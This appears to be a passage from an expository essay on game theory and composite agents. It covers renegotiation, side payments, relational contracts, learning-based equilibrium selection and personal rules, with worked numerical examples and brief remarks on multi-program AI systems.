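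The thesis also describes an experiment with repeated price competition, in which prices were higher when the players had to pay to communicate. That fits the idea that costly communication makes renegotiation harder and threats more credible. But Andersson and Wengström showed that the theory behind this depends on players being able to set any price. If money has a smallest unit, renegotiation no longer rules out any of the relevant agreements.

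On this evidence, people often forgive when they get the chance, but it doesn't follow that cooperation collapses. The people studied were also strangers playing short games. Spouses can scold each other for years, and they can tell much better whether an apology is sincere. An AI system made of several programs might have nothing comparable to a scolding, unless its designers trained the programs to avoid one another's disapproval. For a system without that training, the theory that leaves out emotions may be the better guide.

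### What is left when the waste is gone

Even the strict test doesn't always remove waste. In another of Farrell and Maskin's examples, two firms can each run a high, low or dirty advertising campaign. A high campaign earns 3 against a low one, which earns 0, and two high campaigns earn 1 each. A dirty campaign turns a rival's high campaign against the rival, earning 2 and leaving the rival with −2. All other combinations give both firms 0.

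Patient firms can punish an offender by making it run a high campaign while its rival runs a dirty one. Both would be better off if the offender ran a low campaign and the rival a high one, which would give the offender 0 and the rival 3. But no agreement that passes the weak test lets either firm average more than 2, so no credible agreement would give the rival more than it gets from the punishment. The firms keep the punishment because they can't rely on each other to stick to the better deal.

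The running game is more favorable, because penance there is efficient. But fixed Pareto weights still can't describe the whole. If *w₁* and *w₂* are the weights of the two parts, the weighted totals for one month are:

| Joint action | Weighted total |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2*w₁* + 2*w₂* |
| The first part does penance | −*w₁* + 3*w₂* |
| The second part does penance | 3*w₁* − *w₂* |

Punishing the first part is optimal only if −*w₁* + 3*w₂* ≥ 2*w₁* + 2*w₂*, which means *w₂* must be at least three times *w₁*. Punishing the second part is optimal only if *w₁* is at least three times *w₂*. Both conditions can hold only if both weights are zero.

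Weights that depend on the past can explain the household's behavior. They can be equal in ordinary months, shift to more than three to one in favor of the victim for the month of penance, and then shift back. The augmented state needs to record only which part, if any, owes a penance. This brings the household closer to a single agent than a switch to mutual defection would, since only weights of zero could explain that switch. The penitent household fails only the same-choice test. It passes the sure-loss test after every history, because nothing it could do instead would be better for both spouses.

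Penance also does much less damage than a feud. Suppose again that in 2% of the months in which both spouses mean to cooperate, one of them forgets a favor. If nobody slips during a penance, each spouse averages 1.96 a month in the long run, compared with 1.94 in the forgiving household and 0 in the unforgiving one. If the spouses could bind themselves to cooperate without any punishments, each would average 1.98, so each still loses 0.02 a month because they have no court.

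Efficient punishment is harder for an outsider to detect than a feud. In any single month, a household that punishes this way looks like a couple that bargains efficiently, and over time it looks like one whose balance of power keeps shifting. The couples that Theloudis and colleagues studied also behaved as if their weights shifted, but because wages had changed. To tell punishment from the effect of a wage change, a researcher would have to know whether somebody had broken an agreement just before the weights changed.

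Removing waste doesn't settle which efficient agreement the parts will keep, either. If they are patient enough, equal cooperation passes the strict test, but so does the arrangement in which the husband returns only every second favor. His wife can't offer him an alternative that both would prefer, because there isn't one. Another household with the same tastes and patience could have the roles reversed.

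## How side payments can keep the whole's behavior steady

A wife whose husband returns only every second favor can offer him a better deal if she can pay him. Under the old arrangement, he averages 2.5 a month and she averages 0.5. If he starts returning every favor and she pays him 1 a month in exchange, he gets 3 and she gets 1, so both gain.

The offer works because a payment of 1 lowers her utility by 1 and raises his by 1. Payments in something that both parts value equally cancel out in the sum of their utilities, so that sum depends only on the favors. With such a currency, two parts can settle arguments about shares, and even punish each other, without changing what they do together. This is the strongest case for the view that cooperation makes a composite agent behave like a single utility maximizer.

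### Fines in the running game

Suppose the discount factor is 0.6, so permanent cooperation is worth 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5 to each part. A part that defects owes the other a fine at the start of the next month, before either decides whether to do that month's favor. Once it pays, both cooperate as usual, but if it refuses, both defect forever.

Defecting gains the offender 1 now, and a fine of *F* next month is equivalent to losing 0.6*F* now, so the fine deters defection if it is at least 1.67. The offender will pay when the fine falls due if it is at most 5, because paying leaves it with 5 − *F* and refusing leaves it with 0. A fine of 5 would also compensate the victim in full, since the victim lost 3 (it got −1 instead of 2) and 5 next month is worth 3 now.

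For other discount factors, the fine must lie between 1/δ and 2/(1 − δ). Such a fine exists whenever δ is at least 1/3, so the parts need no more patience under fines than under the threat of permanent defection.

Suppose again that in 2% of months one of two spouses forgets a favor. The forgetful spouse pays the fine, and both cooperate that month as usual. If they are equally forgetful, each averages 1.98 a month in the long run, exactly what they would get if they could bind themselves to cooperate. They averaged 1.96 with penance and 1.94 with a month of mutual defection.

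An outsider who records only the favors can describe this household, before and after a slip, as one agent that maximizes the sum of the two utilities with equal weights. Unequal fixed weights wouldn't fit, because if the wife's weight were larger, the household could always raise its total by moving money from the husband to her, and would do so until he had none left.

The feud that backs up the fine is still a threat that both spouses would want to call off, but a milder threat is enough. Let the fine be 2. A spouse who refuses to pay must do a month of penance, cooperating while the other defects, and then owes the fine again. With a discount factor of 0.6, the totals from the start of the month are:

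| | Offender | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody owes anything | 5 | 5 |
| The offender pays 2 and both cooperate | 3 | 7 |
| The offender refuses and does penance | 0.8 | 7.2 |

The offender prefers to pay. The victim does slightly better from the penance than from the fine, so it has no reason to overlook a refusal. No row is worse for both spouses than any other row, so the agreement passes Farrell and Maskin's weak test of renegotiation. It fails their strict test because, after a refusal, both would prefer a similar agreement with a fine of 2.5, which would give them 2.5 and 7.5.

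### Why money can't do all the work

The couple can't replace penance by answering every refusal with a larger fine while they both go on cooperating, as Baliga and Evans (2000) explain in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*. A part that refused every fine and defected every month would collect 3 a month from a partner that kept cooperating. Each part would therefore need to average at least 3 a month to stay in line, whatever had happened before. Together they would need 6 a month, but cooperation produces only 4. Some threat in the background must therefore involve waste.

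Side payments can keep the waste brief, however. Baliga and Evans prove that if two players are patient enough and can pay each other enough, some equilibrium always passes the strict test. Without payments, sometimes none does. In their construction, a player who deviates faces one period of harmful actions and a fine. Both players then return to the actions with the highest total payoff, but the offender hands over most of its gains every period unless the other player deviates. After the punishment period, the offense therefore changes only the payments. As the players become more patient, every equilibrium that passes the strict test comes close to being efficient.

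For their general proof, Baliga and Evans assume that each player can pay, in every period, more than three times the largest payoff in the game. In the running game, that would be more than 9 a month, for a relationship that gives each part 2. A particular agreement may need far less, like the fine of 2 above. Their theorem also covers only two players, and they concede that a heavily punished player might feel unfairly treated and refuse to pay, even at a cost to itself.

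Their result still doesn't determine how the gains are divided, but with payments the division matters less to an outsider. Two couples who split the gains differently do the same favors and differ only in how much they pay each other.

### The same plan every month

Payments make steady behavior possible, and under fairly general conditions no other behavior gives the parts a higher total. In *Relational Incentive Contracts*, Levin (2003) studied agreements between an employer and a worker that no court enforces, and showed that the best ones can often be stationary, meaning the same plan applies in every period.

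If a plan punishes a part by changing next month's favors, the parts can replace that punishment with a payment that costs the offender just as much, then follow whichever plan has the highest total next month. The offender's incentives stay the same and the total can't fall. Once the parts have done this for every possible offense, each month begins with the same problem, so a plan that is best in one month is best in all of them.

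The total is limited by what the parts can enforce on each other. Let *S* be their joint payoff per period under the agreement, *S*₀ their joint payoff per period if it collapses, and *T* the sum of what each could gain by breaking it today. The agreement can enforce itself if

δ/(1 − δ) × (*S* − *S*₀) ≥ *T*

The left side is the value of the future relationship, and the right side is the temptation to renege. In the running game at 0.6, the relationship is worth 1.5 × 4 = 6 and the two temptations add up to 2. An employer may also be tempted to keep a bonus the worker has earned, so the value of the relationship limits how large a bonus the employer can credibly promise.

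Whether cooperation can last depends only on the parts' total future gains and their total temptation to defect, because payments can shift gains to whoever is most tempted. Suppose the husband's favors cost him 2 instead of 1, so that cooperation gives him 1 a month and his wife 2. His future gains are worth 1.5, less than the 2 he would save by defecting, so without payments the agreement collapses. But the spouses' combined future gains are 4.5, and their combined temptations are 3. If she pays him 0.5 a month, each spouse's future gains are worth 2.25, which is enough to keep both cooperating.

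According to *Relational Contracting, Negotiation*, stationary behavior is best in this literature when the environment doesn't change, nobody outside enforces anything, and money enters each side's payoff linearly. Under these conditions, the whole maximizes the sum of its parts' utilities among the plans that satisfy the inequality.

That last restriction keeps the whole from being an ordinary maximizer. Even if two parts with a discount factor of 0.3 can pay each other freely, they still need the unused action "wreck" to cooperate. The threat of wrecking makes *S*₀ equal to −2, so the future is worth 0.43 × 6 = 2.57. Without that threat, the future is worth 1.71, which is less than the temptations of 2. So the parts are steady from month to month but fail the contraction condition.

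Steadiness can also be wasteful. Levin found that if only the worker knows the current cost of the job, the best agreement may have him put in the same inefficient effort whatever the cost, whereas a single agent who knew the cost would adjust the effort to it.

### Power as a substitute for pay

Managers are often short of cash or limited by company rules that cap bonuses, but they can still promise an employee a bigger say in later decisions. In *Power dynamics in organizations*, Li, Matouschek and Powell (2017) worked out what happens if a manager uses such promises optimally.

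In their model, a manager and an employee choose a project every month. The employee's favorite is always available. The manager's favorite is available only in some months, and only he knows which. He recommends a project, she accepts or overrules him, and the project succeeds only if both work on it. The following numbers fit the model's assumptions:

| Project | Manager gets | Employee gets |
|---|---|---|
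| Her favorite, available in 30% of months | 20 | 10 |
| His favorite, always available | 10 | 20 |
| A safe default | 0 | 0 |

The manager wants him to recommend her favorite whenever he can, which costs him 10 each time. She can't pay him for it, so she keeps track of a promise, the average monthly payoff he can expect from now on. With a discount factor of 0.6, this month counts for 40% of that average and the future for 60%. The formulas of Li and colleagues then imply the following:

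1. She starts with a promise of 16. If he recommends her favorite, he gets 10 this month and the promise rises to 20, since 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 16. If he recommends his own, he gets 20 and the promise falls to 13.3, which also averages 16. He gains nothing by hiding her project, so he is honest about it.
2. The only way to give him 20 on average is to carry out his favorite every month. One month with her project at the start therefore buys him a free hand forever, including in all the later months when her project is available.
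3. If her project wasn't available, he is at 13.3. Recommending her favorite next month would lift the promise to 15.6, and recommending his own would cut it to 8.9.
4. For a promise below 10, the best she can do is draw lots between 10 and 3. A promise of 3 means that she approves only her own favorite from then on and uses the default in the other 70% of months. (She also draws lots between 16 and 20 when the promise lands between them.)

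Li and colleagues prove that the relationship eventually settles into one such regime permanently. With these numbers, the employee ends up unrestricted about 36% of the time and restricted about 64% of the time. With other numbers, the manager may end up using the default every month. More patient people take smaller steps, so they take longer to settle.

Two firms with the same people, projects and information can thus behave in permanently opposite ways because of what happened to be available in their first few months. In the restricted firm, the pair picks the default, which gives both of them nothing, over a project that would give them 10 and 20. No positive Pareto weights can explain that choice. They average 6 and 3 under the restriction, and both would do better if the manager let the employee choose freely. The restriction therefore fails even the weak test of renegotiation, and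 a manager and employee who could discuss it might well abandon it.

If the manager could pay, she wouldn't need any of this. Either favorite is worth a total of 30 to the two of them, so they could carry out either one every month and use money to split the 30.

Powell gives the Sears catalog as an example in Kellogg Insight's *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power* (2017). The catalog had once brought in a large part of the retailer's revenue, and its division gained power until the leadership could no longer overrule it. By the early 1990s the catalog was losing a lot of money, but Sears was still printing it. The example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test it, because a company that was just slow to change could have behaved the same way.

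### Partners who can't see each other's dealings

Even large side payments don't always keep the whole's behavior steady. In *Policies in Relational Contracts* (Barron and Powell, 2015), a manager and her workers can pay each other any amount, but no worker sees how the manager treats the others. So if she cheats one worker, only that worker leaves.

Suppose two people work for her this month, and from next month on she will keep only one. Continuing with Ann is worth 12 in today's terms, and continuing with Bob is worth 10. If she is certain to keep Ann, she can't credibly promise Bob a bonus, because once he has done the work she loses nothing by breaking her word to him. The most she can credibly promise him is 10 multiplied by the probability that she will keep him. To make a reward of 4 credible, she must keep him at least 40% of the time after he does well. She may therefore drop Ann,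 the more valuable worker, because Bob did well the month before, even though nobody is short of cash.

Barron and Powell apply the same reasoning to hiring. A firm that starts when demand is strong hires two workers at once, while a firm that starts when demand is weak hires one and may never hire a second, even after demand picks up. This is because its early promises to the first worker are credible only if he remains hard to replace. They note that this might explain an earlier finding that firms that rely on informal agreements expand more slowly, though other explanations are possible.

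If every worker could see every payment, the bias would disappear. All of them could then leave a manager who cheated any one of them, so cheating would put the firm's whole future at risk, and biased decisions would only make that future less valuable. Levin's inequality adds up the gains of everyone in the relationship, which is valid only if everyone would join in punishing a cheater.

Partners may also not yet know what cooperation would consist of. Chassang (2008), in *Building Routines*, describes a new plant manager who can't tell which of her maintenance team's procedures help. When a procedure fails, she doesn't know whether the team made an honest effort or only looked busy. In his model the two sides can't pay each other, so she sometimes has to punish failure by withdrawing for a while, which leaves both worse off. After a procedure has worked once, she knows it is genuine and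 forgives later failures.

Exploring is therefore expensive, so if two procedures are nearly equally good, the partners do best to stop after finding either one, and they do stop, even if they know a better one exists. Which one they find first depends on chance, such as which spare parts were in stock, so identical plants can settle on routines that have no procedure in common. Each plant then behaves as steadily as a single agent would, but no one could have predicted its routine from the aims of the people in it.

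### What could serve as money inside a person or a machine

For payments to leave behavior unchanged, the parts need a currency that both value equally, that they have enough of, and that is separate from what the whole does. Even for a couple, money meets the last condition only roughly, because whoever receives it spends it. If a husband pays his wife a fine and she buys books with it when he would have bought fishing tackle, the couple's favors stay the same but their purchases change. Studies of which spouse receives a family's income suggest that such changes are common.

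It is harder to find a suitable side payment between the parts of a person. Someone torn between ambition and comfort can compensate the losing side with a free evening, but taking the evening off is itself something the whole person does. The problem is worse between successive selves. A fine due next month for skipping exercise today would fall on next month's self, because the self who skipped would be gone.

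People can bring in someone else to hold them to their promises. In *Promises, Promises*, Carrillo and Dewatripont model a person with inconsistent preferences over time who makes promises and loses money or reputation if he breaks them. If a friend monitors him, the two have to meet, which gives them a chance to renegotiate what he promised. Money that goes to a friend is also a loss to the whole person rather than a payment between his parts.

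Engineers who build a machine out of several programs can design a currency for them. Credits alone would not help a program trained only to make accurate predictions. Credits that bought computing time might help it, but a fine would then slow one program and speed up another, changing the machine's behavior. The engineers could instead make each credit add the same number of points to any program's training score. A fine would then move points from one program to another without changing anything else.

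Programs might still refuse to pay fines unless the software deducted them automatically. Ferreira and Li (2025), in *Governance and Management of Autonomous Organizations*, point out that an organization without outside enforcement has to rely on contracts that are either relational or self-executing. An automatic deduction is self-executing, so the software enforces payment as a court would, and the programs no longer need to threaten each other. But engineers with that much control over the training targets could also give every program the same target, leaving no conflict for the fines to settle.

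## How learning and mistakes select one equilibrium

One couple can end up cooperating while another with the same tastes and patience ends up feuding, and the folk theorem gives no reason to expect either outcome over the other. One way to get a sharper prediction is to model how people reach an equilibrium. Suppose they respond to what others have been doing and occasionally make a mistake. Over a long time, mistakes will push them out of some equilibria more easily than out of others.

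### Counting mistakes in a stag hunt

The usual example is the stag hunt. Each of two hunters chooses to hunt either a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare, which one hunter can catch alone.

| | Second part hunts stag | Second part hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First part hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First part hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Joint stag and joint hare are both equilibria, and both parts prefer joint stag. But hunting stag is at least as good as hunting hare only if the other part is at least 75% likely to hunt stag, because 4 × 0.75 = 3, the payoff from hare. A part that thinks the other is equally likely to do either expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare. Game theorists therefore call joint hare the risk-dominant equilibrium.

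*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* by Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) and a paper by H. Peyton Young in the same issue of *Econometrica* showed how rare mistakes can select one equilibrium. Suppose the 20 hunters in a village each play this game with all the others every day. Each hunter makes the best reply to what the others did the day before, except for a small probability ε of doing the opposite.

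Without mistakes, a village where everyone hunts stag would do so forever, and so would a village where everyone hunts hare. A villager does better with stag if at least 15 of the 19 others hunt it too. If everyone hunts stag, five mistakes on the same day are enough to move the village to hare. Each of the 15 who still hunted stag had only 14 companions, so they switch to hare the next day, and the rest follow a day later. Getting back to stag takes 16 mistakes on one day. As ε shrinks, 16 simultaneous mistakes become far less likely than five, so in the long run the village spends almost all its time hunting hare.

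An outcome is stochastically stable if its long-run share of the time stays above zero as the probability of mistakes approaches zero. Joint hare is the only such outcome here. When there are more than two candidates, Young's method is to find the set of routes to each candidate from all the others that requires the fewest mistakes in total. The candidate with the lowest total is stochastically stable. In two-player, two-action games with two equilibria like these, this method also selects the risk-dominant one, as Newton recounts in *Coalitional stochastic stability*.

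### What the selected outcome maximizes

Joint hare maximizes a potential function, which gives each joint action a number such that, whenever one part changes its action alone, the number changes by exactly as much as that part's payoff. For the stag hunt, set the potential of joint stag to 0. If one part switches to hare, its payoff falls from 4 to 3, so the potential falls to −1. If the other then switches too, its payoff rises from 0 to 3, so the potential rises to 2, its highest value.

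| Joint action | Potential | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 0 | 8 |
| One hunts stag, the other hare | −1 | 3 |
| Both hunt hare | 2 | 6 |

The potential does not include the effect of one part's choice on the other's payoff. A hunter who abandons the stag lowers their own payoff by 1 and the other hunter's by 4, but only the loss of 1 affects the potential.

Learning can lead two parts to the joint action with the highest potential even without a village around them. *Path to Stochastic Stability* (2018) describes log-linear learning, in which one part, picked at random, reconsiders at each step while the other repeats its last action. The part that reconsiders chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(payoff/*T*), where *T* measures how noisy its choices are. According to *Stochastic stability in spatial games*, the share of time the parts spend on each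 joint action is, in the long run, proportional to e^(potential/*T*). In the stag hunt with *T* = 1, they spend 81% of the time on joint hare and 11% on joint stag. With *T* = 0.5, the share for joint hare rises to 98%, and it approaches 100% as *T* approaches zero.

So when the noise is low, an outsider can describe the pair as a single agent that maximizes the potential. Deleting an action that neither part ever uses doesn't change which outcome has the highest potential, so the pair satisfies the contraction condition that threats easily break. But the pair fails the sure-loss test, because its utility function ranks joint hare above joint stag, while both hunters prefer joint stag.

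In the running game, the same procedure would lead parts that learn about single months without memory to defect, because the potential is 0 for mutual cooperation, 1 for a lone defection and 2 for mutual defection.

Some games have no potential. In stone-scissors-paper, the loser of a round can always gain by switching. If the game had a potential, each such switch would raise it, so the two players could take turns raising it forever, which is impossible with only nine joint actions. In other games, a designer can make the potential match the total payoff by rewarding each part for its marginal contribution, the difference its action makes to that total. The voters in Jørgensen and colleagues' simulation who paid for the effect of their votes on others faced a similar incentive, and the single-agent model predicted them best.

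Learners' attitudes to risk also affect which equilibrium they reach. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) proves that large populations settle on the equilibrium with the highest payoff if the learners like risk enough, and otherwise on the one with the best guaranteed payoff. In the stag hunt, they settle on hunting stag if they would take an even chance of 4 or nothing over a certain 3, and otherwise on hunting hare.

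### Splitting a surplus

Young also applied this approach to bargaining. In his model, two bargainers each demand a share of a surplus. If the demands add up to no more than the surplus, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Every split that uses up the whole surplus is an equilibrium. The bargainers come from two large groups, such as landlords and tenants. Each bases its demand on a sample of the other group's recent demands, but occasionally makes a mistake.

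Suppose a landlord and a tenant split 10 in steps of 0.1. A landlord's utility equals the money received, and a tenant's equals its square root, so tenants are more averse to risk. They start at 5 each, and then a few landlords demand 5.1 by mistake. A tenant who still asks for 5 risks getting nothing, whereas asking for 4.9 lowers the tenant's utility by only 1%. Tenants therefore concede once about 1% of the landlords in their samples have asked for more. Landlords would lose 2% of their utility by conceding 0.1, so it takes twice as many mistakes to move them. Over time, mistakes shift the split toward the landlords until conceding 0.1 would lower both sides' utility by the same percentage, at about 6.7 for the landlord and 3.3 for the tenant.

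That split, which economists call the Nash bargaining solution, maximizes the product of the two utilities. The product rises whenever one side gains and the other doesn't lose, so maximizing it never selects an outcome when another available one is better for both, unlike maximizing the potential in the stag hunt. The product is much closer than the potential to what people usually mean by a group's utility function.

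Fixed Pareto weights still don't describe the outcome, because the weighted sum of utilities picks the same split only if the weights change with the surplus. The tenant's weight must be about 3.7 times the landlord's for a surplus of 10, and 7.3 times for a surplus of 40. The product also uses each side's gain in utility over what it would get without a deal, so a change in those prospects can change the split.

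Patience also affects the result. Robles (2003), in *Evolution, Bargaining, and Time Preferences*, added discount factors to Young's model and found that each side's discount factor acts as its bargaining weight, the exponent on its utility in the product. If both sides value money linearly, discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 would give them 64% and 36% of it. These results concern customs that form among many bargainers, whereas two spouses who have only ever bargained with each other have no precedents from other bargainers to sample.

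### Learning rules built for good outcomes

Engineers who write the learning rule can aim for something better than the highest potential. Pradelski and Young (2010), in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, designed a rule for agents that observe only their own actions and payoffs. An agent in the "content" state nearly always repeats its usual action, but it occasionally tries another and may switch if the payoff is higher. If its payoff drops for two periods in a row while its own action stays the same, it becomes "discontent" and tries actions at random. The higher its current payoff, the more likely it is to settle on the action it is trying.

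As experiments become rarer, agents that follow this rule spend nearly all their time in the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. In one of Pradelski and Young's examples, two players get 40 each if both choose the safe option and 50 each if both choose the bold one. If only one chooses the bold option, that player gets 10 and the other gets 30. The mistake-counting method selects the safe equilibrium, but this rule selects the bold one because, under it, both equilibria are equally hard to disrupt and discontent agents settle more readily on the one that pays more.

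The advantage is small unless experiments are extremely rare. With the example's numbers and an experiment rate of one in a million, a discontent pair is only about 1.3 times as likely to settle on the bold choices as on the safe ones in any given period. The theorem also requires that each agent can always affect the other's payoff. The stag hunt fails this condition because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other does, so the other can never make it discontent.

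Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, went further with a rule that leads to the highest total payoff even when that outcome isn't an equilibrium. Under this rule, an agent becomes discontent after almost any change in its payoff. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent 1/2, mutual defection gives each 1/3, and a lone defector gets 2/3 while the other gets 0. If ε sets the rate of experimentation, the chance that two discontent agents settle on a joint action is proportional to ε^(2 − total payoff). The exponent is 1 for mutual cooperation and 4/3 for every other outcome, so as ε shrinks, the pair spends nearly all its time cooperating.

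These agents don't threaten each other and needn't know that others exist. Marden and colleagues contrast this with the folk theorem, which requires players to react to one another's behavior. They propose the rule for wind farms, where each turbine affects the wind that reaches the others in ways engineers understand poorly. The farm then maximizes total power, although no turbine has information about the total.

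This is the clearest example so far of parts that act like one maximizer, but much of their unity comes from the engineers. The theorem assumes that every agent follows the rule and doesn't show that doing so is in any agent's interest. The engineers may also set the Pareto weights unintentionally. Pradelski and Young point out that under their own rule, scaling up one agent's payoffs gives that agent more weight in the total.

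### Where mistakes come from and how long they take

The comparison of five mistakes with sixteen assumes that villagers err equally often whatever the village is hunting. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, argue that this is hard to justify if mistakes represent experiments, since people who already get the highest possible payoff have little reason to experiment. They prove that if mistake rates can differ between situations, then for each long-run outcome that could persist without mistakes, there is some choice of small rates that selects it.

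In the village, suppose the mistake rate is ε when most people hunt hare but ε^*a* when most hunt stag. The village then leaves joint stag with a probability of order ε^(5*a*) and joint hare with a probability of order ε^16, so it ends up hunting stag if *a* is above 3.2. When *a* is 3.2, a mistake rate of one in ten when most hunt hare corresponds to about one in 1,600 when most hunt stag. Dividing the mistake rate near joint stag by ten at every value of ε would not change which equilibrium is selected, because a constant factor stops mattering as ε shrinks.

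This is a serious objection to any prediction that leaves mistakes unexplained. Log-linear learning partly answers it by making a mistake less likely the more payoff the player loses by it. It still selects joint hare, because a hunter loses 1 by deviating from joint stag and 3 by deviating from joint hare. But applying it to a real group requires evidence that the group's mistakes follow this pattern.

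Selection can also take too long to matter. With a mistake rate of 1%, five or more villagers err on the same day about once in 730,000 days, or 2,000 years. A village that starts with joint stag will in practice keep it, so the best predictor of the village's behavior is how it began. With a mistake rate of 10%, five or more villagers err on the same day about once in 23 days.

Small groups switch between equilibria much faster than large ones. Two parts that use log-linear learning with *T* = 0.5 take about 18 steps on average to go from joint stag to joint hare, and about 865 to go back. The long wait is therefore a good objection to predictions about large populations, but a weaker objection to predictions about a household or a machine with a few parts.

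### Learning strategies instead of actions

The villagers learn which action to take, whereas spouses who rely on threats have to learn whole strategies. To see how the same reasoning might apply to strategies, suppose the parts in the running game choose only between always defecting and the threat of permanent defection. If both use the threat, each gets 2/(1 − δ). If only one does, it gets −1 and the other gets 3. If both always defect, each gets 0.

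Cooperation is an equilibrium when δ is at least 1/3, and the game is then another stag hunt. Cooperating under the threat is worthwhile if the other player does the same with probability at least (1 − δ)/(2δ), which is 75% when δ is 0.4, 50% when it is 0.5, and less than 6% when it is 0.9. Counting mistakes therefore selects cooperation only when δ is above 1/2.

Adding more strategies can overturn this result. Volij (2001), in *In defense of DEFECT*, supposes that players choose among small programs, care only about their long-run average payoff, and prefer the simpler of two programs that earn the same. The threat of permanent defection requires a program with two internal states, one for cooperating and one for punishing. If everyone uses it, nobody ever punishes, so a one-state program that always cooperates earns just as much. Players switch to it, and then the best reply is to always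 defect. Volij proves that always defecting is the only stochastically stable program, and that this holds under any model of mistakes, because the population can't settle on any other program.

An idle threat disappears in this model because keeping it is a burden and brings no benefit. Mistakes can make it useful again. Volij reports that Fudenberg and Maskin found in 1990 that cooperation was the only outcome to survive in a noisy version of the game, under a particular assumption about players' beliefs about mistakes. A household where someone occasionally forgets a favor may therefore keep its threats longer than one where nobody ever forgets.

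Without the preference for simplicity, a population may never settle. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes how cooperation unravels even from an equilibrium. In a population that plays tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperators do equally well, so their numbers can drift upward by chance. Once there are enough of them, defectors can spread by exploiting them. Reciprocators later displace the defectors, and the cycle starts again. Something like this can happen to every equilibrium of the game if the players may use any strategy. Any fixed utility function over joint actions that describes such a population is too permissive to predict anything.

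Other results depend heavily on which strategies the players may use. In *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Linster (1994) found that either cooperative or defecting programs tend to evolve, depending on how much the future matters. In *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026), the set of starting points that lead to pure defection shrinks to nothing as the available strategies get longer. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) studies two programs that learn by trial and error and remember one round. Whether permanent defection is stable as a threat depends on their discount factor, how often they explore and how much cooperation is worth. The same question matters for programs that set prices.

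*A Coupling Approach to Analyzing Games with Dynamic Environments* (2022) extends the usual mistake-counting technique to a special class of history-dependent games, but notes that it is unclear how to apply the technique to such games in general.

### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments can show which equilibrium people reach. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. After each round, a random draw decided whether a pair would continue, so the probability of continuing served as the discount factor. Participants played several of these repeated games in a row, usually with different partners.

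The survey estimates how often people would cooperate in the first round with the payoffs from Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan's 1978 experiment. These payoffs match those of the running game except for the zero point and the scale. In both games, defecting against a cooperator gains half as much as mutual cooperation is worth, and cooperating against a defector loses the same amount.

| Probability of continuing | 1978 experiment | First repeated game (estimate) | Seventh (estimate) | Fifteenth (estimate) |
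|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 19% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 30% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 36% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners hardly respond to the chance of meeting again, but experienced players respond strongly. This may explain the modest effect among the 1978 participants, who played only one repeated game under each condition, against a programmed opponent.

The 50% estimate at a continuation probability of one half falls exactly where the two-strategy calculation above gives a tie. If people cooperated whenever cooperation was an equilibrium, nearly everyone would have done so there, since the threshold is only one third. The survey also concludes from all the data that cooperation becomes common only if it is a good choice even for someone quite unsure what the other player will do. The match at one half may be partly luck, since the figures come from a statistical model that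 pools many different games and, by the fifteenth game, rests on only 1,030 participants. At least one of the survey's two authors worked on the experiments that produced 67% of the choices, but the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

Learning therefore narrows the possibilities but still leaves more than one. Even when 81% of first-round choices are cooperative, if players meet at random and choose independently, both players in a pair cooperate in that round only about 65% of the time. The other pairs have the same payoffs and prospects but start with at least one defection.

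Players also differ in how they respond to a defection. In the largest experiment in the survey, with 672 participants, Dal Bó and Fréchette asked people to specify complete strategies. Most chose to always defect, to threaten permanent defection, or to play tit-for-tat. As with the forgiving and unforgiving households, an outsider can distinguish a pair using the threat from a pair playing tit-for-tat only after someone defects.

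## Personal rules among a person's successive selves

The parts of a composite agent can exist at different times. A man who drinks on Monday evening leaves the hangover to his Tuesday self, and the two selves may disagree about whether the evening was worth it. *Hyperbolic Discount Functions, Undersaving, and Savings Policy* (Laibson, 1996) models a person as "a composite of autonomous temporal selves," each of which controls spending for one period and leaves the remaining wealth to the next.

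A person's successive selves can't sue or pay one another, and each acts only once. But today's self cares what later selves will do, so it may behave well to keep them from behaving badly.

### Present bias

Suppose an evening of drinking gives a person 4 units of utility tonight and a hangover that takes away 6 tomorrow. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, the hangover counts for 5.4 tonight, so he should abstain. Now suppose he also halves the weight of everything after today. The hangover then counts for only 2.7, and he gains 1.3 by drinking.

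Economists call this extra weight on the present "present bias". It doesn't affect comparisons between two later dates, because it halves the value of both. Today, the drinker values drinking tomorrow at 0.5 × (0.9 × 4 − 0.81 × 6) = −0.63, so he wants to abstain tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes, he drinks. He fails the same-plan test every day, although he never learns anything new.

*Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control* (Ainslie, 2012) reviews experiments in which people and pigeons prefer a larger, later reward while both rewards are distant, then switch to the smaller, earlier one as it gets close.

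### A rule that enforces itself

The drinker can do better if he expects one lapse to lead to others. The table shows what a spree starting tonight is worth to him tonight, compared with abstaining from now on.

| Length of the spree | Value to tonight's self |
|---|---|
| 1 night | 1.30 |
| 2 nights | 0.67 |
| 3 nights | 0.10 |
| 4 nights | −0.41 |
| Every night from now on | −5.00 |

If drinking tonight means drinking every night afterwards, he gains 1.3 tonight but loses 6.3, in today's terms, over the later nights. He therefore abstains, and so does each later self for the same reason. The threat of drinking every night is credible because, once he expects to do so whatever he does tonight, abstaining tonight would give up 1.3 and gain him nothing.

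A personal rule is a policy a person keeps because breaking it once would change what he expects of himself later. Formally, it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium among his successive selves, which *Repeated games with present biased preferences* (Chade, Prokopovych and Smith, 2008) describes as a conventional way to analyze conflicts among them.

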